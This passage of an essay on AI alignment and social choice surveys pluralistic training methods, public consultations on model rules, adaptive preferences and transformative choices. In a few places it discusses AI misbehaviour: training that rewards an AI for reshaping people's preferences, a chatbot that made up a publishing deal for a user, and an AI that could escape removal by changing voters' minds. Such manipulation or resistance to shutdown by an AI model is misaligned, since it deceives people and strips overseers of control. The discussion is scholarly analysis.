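Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't restrict how a chatbot talks to each user in private, as long as nobody else has a stake in the conversation. It does apply when other people have a stake, as they would if a chatbot explained how to build a bomb only to users who wanted to know. Sen's paradox also applies if users care about what the chatbot tells other people. Tailoring answers to each user doesn't help with the existence question.

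One person can belong to several groups at once, such as young people, nurses and Spanish speakers. With 20 such groups there are more than a million possible combinations, far too many to train a model for each. Brodkey and colleagues found a way to train one model that serves all the groups, using one comparison from each user. Within every group, no fixed answer or mix of answers would be much more popular than the model's answers.

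They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. In the group that each method served worst, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. The method also depends on someone listing the right groups in advance. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a model that treats everyone alike.

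Other methods, which don't need a list, cluster raters by their choices or fit a small set of reward models that together reproduce the split among raters. The chatbot can then offer several answers side by side or pick the one that suits the user. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailored answers could narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already think. For example, an abstainer's friends could each have a chatbot that agreed with them about her.

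### Protecting small groups

If everyone must share one model, a developer can at least train it to give more weight to the groups it serves worst. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares three ways to train a shared model, with countries or American demographic groups as the groups. The first uses the average of the groups' rewards, and the second, maximin, uses only the lowest group's reward. The third, which is the paper's own method, keeps a running record of how well the model has served each group and shifts weight towards those that are behind. If one group's record is 0.8 and another's is 0.6, the second gets about seven times as much weight.

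The adaptive method improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging. It also did better overall than maximin in most tests. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and their task was to match how each group answers opinion surveys. During training, another model predicted each group's answers, so a group whose answers were predicted wrongly could get plenty of weight and still not get what it wanted.

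Proportional methods give each view a share of the chatbot's answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that both standard methods can let the larger side of a near-tie determine every answer. In their alternative, the developer finds each answer's lowest level of support against any other answer, then gives the answers shares in proportion to those levels. In the AI tutor example, the lowest levels are 51% for "yes", 49% for "it depends" and 0% for "no". The chatbot would say "yes" to 51% of the people who asked and "it depends" to 49%, matching the shares of raters who put those answers first.

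The match isn't always exact, because comparisons of pairs don't fully reveal how many people put each answer first. Kim and colleagues also proved that no method can both guarantee each group some minimum fraction of its proportional share and always choose an answer that beats every other head to head. They tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Viewers preferred RLHF's recommendation to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. But RLHF gave some viewers' favourites no share, while the proportional method gave every favourite at least 49% of its fair share.

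Groups also had much less to gain by lying under the proportional method. When a group misreported its preferences, its favourite film's share of the recommendations rose by 6 percentage points on average under RLHF, and by about 0.1 percentage points under a version of the proportional method that slightly favours popular films.

A developer can also divide influence among raters over time. If the majority decides each of a thousand training comparisons, the same 60% of raters can win them all. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies rules under which the other 40% would get their preferred outcome in a proportionate number of rounds. These rules, like giving voters credits to use across many decisions, suit a chatbot because it makes a huge number of small choices.

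### Weighing a model's effects on people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from how much each person gains or loses from a model's choices. Suppose a chatbot's answers differ only in how cautious and how long they are. The model's *impact* is how much caution and length its choices add compared with choosing answers at random. An impact of +0.2 caution and +0.1 length is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to Ruth, who values caution at 3 and length at −1, and −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3 to Omar, who values caution at −2 and length at 1.

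The total is 0.2, but Omar would be better off with random answers. A developer could set a floor so that nobody falls below zero. An impact of +0.1 caution and +0.2 length meets this floor because it is worth 0.1 to Ruth and 0 to Omar, but it lowers the total to 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that setting a floor amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Once the effects are known, the developer can easily calculate how much protecting each person reduces the benefit to everyone else.

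They also show that under certain assumptions, RLHF has the same average effects as picking a random rater for each question and giving the answer that rater prefers. Kim and colleagues found that the majority takes everything, but the two results are compatible because they assume different amounts of pressure in step 4. The random-rater result matches the chatbot that gave the more popular answer 51% of the time, and Kim and colleagues' result matches the chatbot with no penalty for straying. In the random-rater version, a person's influence depends on how often she is the rater, so someone who never rates has none.

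The researchers applied the framework to four sets of real choices: who should get a donated kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and which of two chatbot answers is better. People mostly wanted the same things when choosing about kidneys and food, but differed over how much each mattered. They often wanted opposite things when choosing about crashes and chatbot answers.

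Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data did worse than they would have with random answers, whether the model maximised total utility, used RLHF or followed random raters. Guaranteeing each person a minimum removed these losses but lowered the average, mainly because satisfying a small number of people left everyone else worse off. Opponents of AI could well be among those few if a developer ever included them.

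These calculations about fitted preferences assumed that a short list of features captured what people wanted. A "loss" here is a set of decisions that a participant would dislike. The researchers didn't measure outcomes for people who needed a kidney.

### Asking the public

Developers have also consulted people about the rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting some 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers chose among the statements by multiplying each one's levels of agreement in different opinion groups, so a statement scored low if any group rejected it.

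The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and maths. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, helps small groups find a shared position. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafts several joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks a winner with an explicit voting rule. The members then criticise the winner and the AI revises it. British participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

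OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the US. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec.

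The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It pointed out that people who judge single answers may not consider wider risks, such as mass political persuasion.

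OpenAI acknowledged that everyone in the study had to be able to read English, that the company chose the prompts, and that nobody asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The study focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It therefore found places where the Spec differed from most people's views, but it didn't test a way to settle conflicts between people. OpenAI made the final decisions and said that the rules with the highest authority were the least likely to change.

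### What the companies' rules tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec handles most conflicts of opinion by having models serve whoever is asking. It tells models to help with requests from across the range of opinion and not to steer users towards the models' own agenda. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Spec that discourages models from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a public reference that people can criticise and help to improve.

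In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, and to take seriously the views of those who would object. Claude is also asked to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

The constitution accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. This is a modest use of extrapolated preferences, because the user can correct Claude if it guesses wrong.

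Both sets of rules protect users from an AI that becomes too involved in their lives, but they offer less to people who don't want it involved at all. Anthropic's constitution concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Many opponents would agree, but the concession doesn't give them a say in whether Anthropic builds the next model.

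### People who never rate an answer

Most of these methods decide how a model should answer someone who is already using it. Helen, the bookkeeper, doesn't rate answers, and a method that tailors answers to groups can't place her in one because she has no account. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no training method can correct for unrepresentative feedback or recover options that nobody offered. For example, raters who are asked to compare two chatbot answers can't choose "I would rather have asked a person."

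The same gap affects people whom an AI contacts on someone else's behalf. If an agent phones a hair salon for a user, the user may rate the call, but the receptionist usually can't. The developer could ask her to rate it too. It could also recruit some of its raters at random from the whole population and show them what agents do to other people, as well as what chatbots tell their users. That would give people who abstain from AI some influence over how it treats them. Those who object to any contact with AI might still refuse to take part, and someone would have to consult them another way.

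Opponents need a chance to speak before there is a model to rate. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list the points in a system's development where the public could have a say. The first is the decision whether to build the system for a given purpose at all, and they accept that the answer may be no. They hold that everyone the system affects has a stake in that decision, including people who will never use it. They note that a few people currently make most of the important choices about how AI systems are built.

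## When are preferences the wrong thing to combine?

Asking more people, and asking them earlier, would give a developer a fuller record of what people want. But most of the methods so far treat those wishes as fixed, even though using AI can change them.

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the story in *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) to question whether policies should be judged by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he couldn't have them. Elster calls a preference that people fit to their options in this way an *adaptive preference*. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he no longer wants them.

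Suppose the bank used by Helen, the bookkeeper who avoids AI, closes its telephone line. A year later she tells a pollster that she never much liked talking to bank staff. The bank could cite her answer as evidence that closing the line did no harm. Adaptation can also hide a wish for augmentation. A man who can't afford a memory implant may decide that implants are vulgar, and a survey would then count him among the people who don't want one.

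Adapting one's preferences to circumstances can be sensible. A 40-year-old who stops hoping to play professional football is probably better off. But it is a mistake to use an adapted preference to justify the restriction that caused it.

### Making people easier to satisfy

An AI can change other people's minds, as the fox changed his own, and its training may reward it for doing so. Suppose Martin wants to spend four evenings a week with friends and manages two, so he gets 50% of what he wants. An AI could raise that figure to 75% by helping him arrange a third evening, or to 100% by keeping him entertained until he wanted only two. Training the AI to maximise that percentage would reward the second result, even if nobody intended it.

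*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Standard reinforcement learning scores outcomes with one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. An evening alone might score badly by Martin's preferences in January but well by those he has in December.

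"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" shows that existing training methods can systematically encourage an AI to influence people in questionable ways. It also compares eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change, and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. One cautious definition lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have, which often leaves doing nothing as the only option.

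Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think AI can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should limit that influence rather than try to eliminate it. They point out that people have preferences at several levels, from passing urges to lifelong values, and form many of them by acting and using tools. An AI should therefore not set someone's urges against her values or make her factual beliefs less accurate. If it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

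Two of their other limits show how hard this is. *Reflective endorsement* requires the person to approve of how things went when she looks back at the end. Martin's case would pass, because by then he is content with two evenings. *Bounded influence* caps how far and how fast the AI may move someone's preferences compared with a baseline. If Martin would have wanted 3.8 evenings after a year without the AI, and wants 2 after a year with it, a cap of half an evening would forbid what the AI did.

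But a cap on preference change would also stop an AI tutor from giving a bored child a love of reading. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of leaving the child alone. They accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline where their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Somebody has to judge which changes are improvements, and the person's preferences can't settle that because they are the thing being changed.

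### How much does AI change what people want?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

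Adding up the published counts of people's first choices shows where that gap came from:

| Chat partner | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Human (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

The preferences of people who talked to an AI barely changed overall, while those who talked to a human became much keener on humans. So this experiment is better evidence that human company attracts people than that AI draws them away from it. Some of the change also looks like learning, unlike the fox's change of mind, because people who had wanted a human but got an AI found it more supportive than they had expected.

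The same researchers worked with OpenAI on a longer experiment, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers assigned conversation topics at random. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people told to discuss personal matters and fell by 1.2 points among those told to discuss other things.

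Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so we can't tell what would have happened over a month without AI. But the difference between topics suggests that personal conversations caused much of the shift. The results also leave out more than 60% of the people who enrolled, mostly because they dropped out or missed tasks. And the experiment recorded what people said they would choose rather than whom they later confided in. Even so, a developer who asked people how much AI they wanted in their lives might get a different answer a month later, partly because of the developer's own product.

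AI may affect political opinions too. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants reflected on policies with an AI before discussing them in groups. Their positions on a 7-point scale moved by 0.42 points on average before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the control group. The control group then moved more during the discussion, so the AI may partly have sped up changes that would have happened anyway. The researchers note that the early shift could reflect either careful thought or unwanted steering.

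*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to tell these apart. In a deliberative poll, members of the public receive balanced information, discuss it and then answer the questions again. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an AI about proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and checked how closely their changes of opinion matched those in the polls. Half of the twelve topics concern people's dealings with chatbots, and for those topics the chat is itself a source of evidence. This seems a better test of influence than asking people whether they are satisfied, but it only works for questions that people can learn about through discussion.

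### Choosing to become someone else

Discussion is less useful to someone who is deciding whether to have a new kind of experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which can change a person's plans and whose company she prefers.

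Paul's main example is having a child. Rushton quotes her conclusion in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*: people who have never had a child can't make an informed, rational choice about it by imagining what it would be like and putting a value on that. Paul concludes only that this way of deciding fails, not that becoming a parent is irrational.

Augmentation could fail in the same way. Suppose Tom is considering a permanent implant that links his memory and attention to an AI. He can study the surgery and talk to people who have had it, but he can't know how it will feel. He now loves long, slow conversations, but with the implant he might find them dull and not miss them.

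In *Opting*, an essay from the 1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described four features of such decisions. They transform a person's beliefs and utilities, they can't be undone, the person knows both facts while choosing, and the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" in her life, so that she may go on measuring her success against it. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted *opting* with *converting*, in which a person feels she has no choice, and *drifting*, in which she doesn't realise she is committing herself to a different life. Tom would be drifting if he went from a reminder app to an earpiece to a small implant without ever deciding to become a different sort of person.

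Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. On whether he was right to do it, she asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

Tom's case can be put in numbers if we assume that his present and future values fit on one scale:

| | By Tom's present values | By the values he would have with the implant |
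| --- | --- | --- |
| Life without the implant | 8 | 2 |
| Life with the implant | 4 | 9 |

If only his present values count, he should refuse. But ignoring one's later self can be foolish. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog imagines someone who loves Disney World and can buy a year's pass that starts when he turns 80. Judged by his present values, he should pay a lot for it, even though he expects to care much less about Disney World by then.

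If only the later values count, Tom should accept. But the same reasoning would justify giving Yudkowsky heroin, since he would think it was a great idea once he was addicted.

Another answer, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to compromise by treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group and giving each a weight. If Tom's two sets of values count equally, the implant averages 6.5 and refusing it averages 5, but if his present values get more than about 64% of the weight, he should refuse. This turns one person's decision into a small aggregation problem, with the usual difficulty of finding a common scale. It also counts a self who will exist only if Tom has the surgery, much like the posthumans whose wishes an AI's designer might or might not include.

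Paul suggests choosing instead by whether one wants to discover the new life for its own sake. This suits someone who seeks augmentation out of curiosity, but an AI can't infer that wish from a forecast of how contented he will be. Refusing doesn't keep Tom as he is, either. Rushton notes that someone who decides in her early twenties never to risk such an experience will still be a different person by middle age. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves* makes a related point about emigrants, whose values tend to move towards those of their new country. If most of Tom's friends get implants, his values may change even without the surgery.

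None of these answers is strong enough to justify overruling Tom. An AI should probably leave the decision to him, try to keep it reversible for as long as possible, and avoid leading him into it by small steps.

### Decisions that only look like choices

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, worries that AI will push people into converting or drifting while they believe they are opting. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to meet an agent in his town. The chatbot had made it all up. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

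Ji's more ordinary example involves no false statements. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI is also automating the junior jobs she hopes to get.

Ji asks AI systems and the institutions that use them to meet three standards. *Existential honesty* means admitting what a prediction can't show. If a clinic's AI tells Tom that 92% of recipients are glad they had the implant, it should add that they are judging by values they acquired with it. *Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to people's circumstances, because someone with no family or teacher to consult may rely entirely on one recommendation. *Counterfactual reparation* means helping people return to options they lost by following bad guidance. A clinic could pay for retraining if Tom lost his career, but it couldn't restore the mind he had before a permanent implant.

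These standards are reasonable, but it is hard to tell an illusion of choice from an ordinary choice that somebody influenced. Ji accepts that families, schools and markets have always shaped what people hope for, but thinks AI differs because it compresses years of experiment and second thoughts into one confidently presented plan. AI could also give people more real choices. A student in a poor town, for example, might learn from a chatbot about careers that nobody around her has heard of.

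### A kind master

Suppose an AI avoids all these faults, manipulating nobody and giving each person as much contact as they want. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would still be unfree if the AI had the power to do otherwise.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that once computers had control, people might survive only as their pets, and only if they were lucky. A kind owner may let a dog go anywhere in the house, but can withdraw that permission at any time.

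Sparrow draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. In Philip Pettit's version, one party *dominates* another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A democratic government interferes all the time, through taxes and speed limits, but citizens can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it.

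Sparrow argues that an AI that asks people what they want and then does it would be listening only because it chose to. Even if it were certain never to want to harm anyone, it would still be able to. People would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Locking in the AI's motives would also lock in its idea of people's interests, including any mistakes. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all, which is close to the opponents' position.

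No aggregation rule answers this objection by itself. Two AIs could follow the same rule and make identical decisions for 100 people, yet one could abandon the rule tomorrow while the other couldn't, because people can switch that one off. The two AIs would still score equally under a majority vote, a sum of utilities or a Nash bargain over those decisions, since everyone gets the same results from both.

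People might care about the difference, and the rule could count that preference. If enough of them wanted an off switch, an AI that followed the rule would give them one, but they would depend on the AI to hand it over. If 90 of the 100 didn't mind being pets, a majority vote would leave the other 10 without a switch as well.

A binding power to refuse or remove the AI would limit what it could do, as well as what it chose to do. If Helen alone could refuse, the AI would have to stay out of her dealings, though her rivals could still use it. Removing it altogether would take a collective power, which people could use only if the AI couldn't disable the off switch and they could manage without it. A town that needs the AI to run its water supply can't credibly threaten to turn the AI off.

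The AI must also be unable to determine what the people who can remove it want. Suppose removal takes a majority and 60 of the 100 people favour it. The AI could avoid removal by changing ten of their minds. That is a smaller shift than Shi and colleagues measured among people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT, although their result concerned whom to confide in, a much less serious question than whether to remove an AI.

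Someone must also have the power to remove the AI. If only the developer has it, the developer simply replaces the AI as people's master, and if everyone has it, a single opponent can decide for everybody. The power of removal therefore needs its own voting rule, but that rule would constrain the AI even if the AI disagreed with the result.

Sparrow's standard may be too demanding. Any 99 people could overpower the hundredth if they all decided to, and the police who protect her could abuse their power too. A strong AI might stop people from dominating each other, which was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting one to guard the Solar System. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, but insists that this is something to fear rather than look forward to. Sparrow's objection is still serious, because people have practical ways to remove a government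 but may have no way to remove an AI that can outthink them.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers an alternative to adding up preferences. He argues that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. He considers each person's complaint separately, so many small complaints don't add up to a large one. In his example, a technician is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast, and Scanlon thinks we should do so however many people are watching.

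In the apartment block, an AI service in the lounge would make each of 10 abstainers lose 10 units and each of 60 users gain 1. Scanlon's test and the total both favour refusing the service. With 600 users, the total would favour the service by 500 units, but Scanlon's test would still favour refusing it because no single user's complaint would be any stronger.

An opponent of AI who fears that it will kill her has a strong complaint against letting a company take that risk. But a patient who will die without a drug that only an advanced AI can design has a strong complaint against a ban. Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to reduce a complaint in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. Doing so makes a 1% risk of death count far less than the patient's near-certain death, while otherwise the two may count equally. An opponent who thinks machine minds are wrong in themselves has a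 weaker case, because Scanlon counts objections about what a principle does to particular people.

The augmentation seeker does better, because Tom could reasonably reject a ban on implants that rested only on other people's distaste. Helen, in turn, could reject a principle that let employers require implants. An AI following these principles would help Tom but not a firm that made implants a condition of employment. It would still need to know what people want, because the strength of a complaint depends on what the loss means to someone in that position. It wouldn't need to count how many people share the complaint.

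### Doing a job well

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant. Human professionals already work this way. For example, a surgeon decides whether to operate by applying medical standards, rather than by polling the public or simply doing what the patient asks.

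An AI in a surgeon's role would tell Tom that the implant might change what he values, offer a removable version first if there was one, and refuse to fit an unsafe device. It wouldn't flatter him into having surgery. If someone opposed to AI phoned the clinic, an AI receptionist would tell her it was an AI and fetch a person. It could treat her well without deciding whether she was right about AI.

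But she may object to giving the job to an AI at all, and standards for doing a job well don't settle that. Roles such as lifelong AI companion also lack a long professional tradition to draw on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in each role to negotiate its standards, which again raises the problem of combining preferences, including who takes part and what happens if they don't agree. The negotiation should at least be easier, since people who disagree about what makes a good life can agree that a receptionist shouldn't lie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also envisage many AI systems with different jobs, so no single system would need the power that worries Sparrow.

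### Other people's backyards

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith thinks a good agent gives other people's preferences some weight for their own sake, but doesn't base its whole ethics on them, since some people are sadists. He also looks for guidance in the liberal tradition of respecting boundaries. The Clippy of the title is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would kill everyone to get more material.

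Carlsmith imagines people who love paperclips but are kind and obey the law. They fill their garages with paperclips and leave everyone else alone. Someone who wants to stop them has what Carlsmith calls a "meddling preference", an external preference about a space that properly belongs to others. But people's control over their own space has limits. They may not torture a child at home, or a digital mind on a home computer.

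This is the simplest of the three approaches for someone who wants augmentation. Tom's brain is his own, so the AI should let him have the implant if the surgery is safe for others. An opponent who fears for her life can demand protection, because an AI that killed her would cross the most important boundary. If she only dislikes the existence of machine minds in someone else's laboratory, her wish looks like meddling, and the AI would leave the laboratory alone.

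But boundaries don't protect anyone's share of the future. Carlsmith supposes that the paperclip lovers are cleverer and work better together than everyone else, and gradually come to own most of the world's resources without cheating anyone. Others keep comfortable backyards, but most of the distant galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, though a very different wrong from murder. Augmented people could gain power in the same lawful way, and Helen might keep her home and her right to refuse AI while losing nearly all her influence. Deciding how much to tax the successful group, or where one person's space ends and another's begins, would again require weighing everyone's preferences.

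The number of parties with preferences could also grow. Carlsmith argues that if AIs come to matter morally, people should not deny them influence merely because their values differ from human values. Turning off such an AI might then cross a boundary too, and the off switch that protected people from domination by the AI would give them the same kind of power over it.
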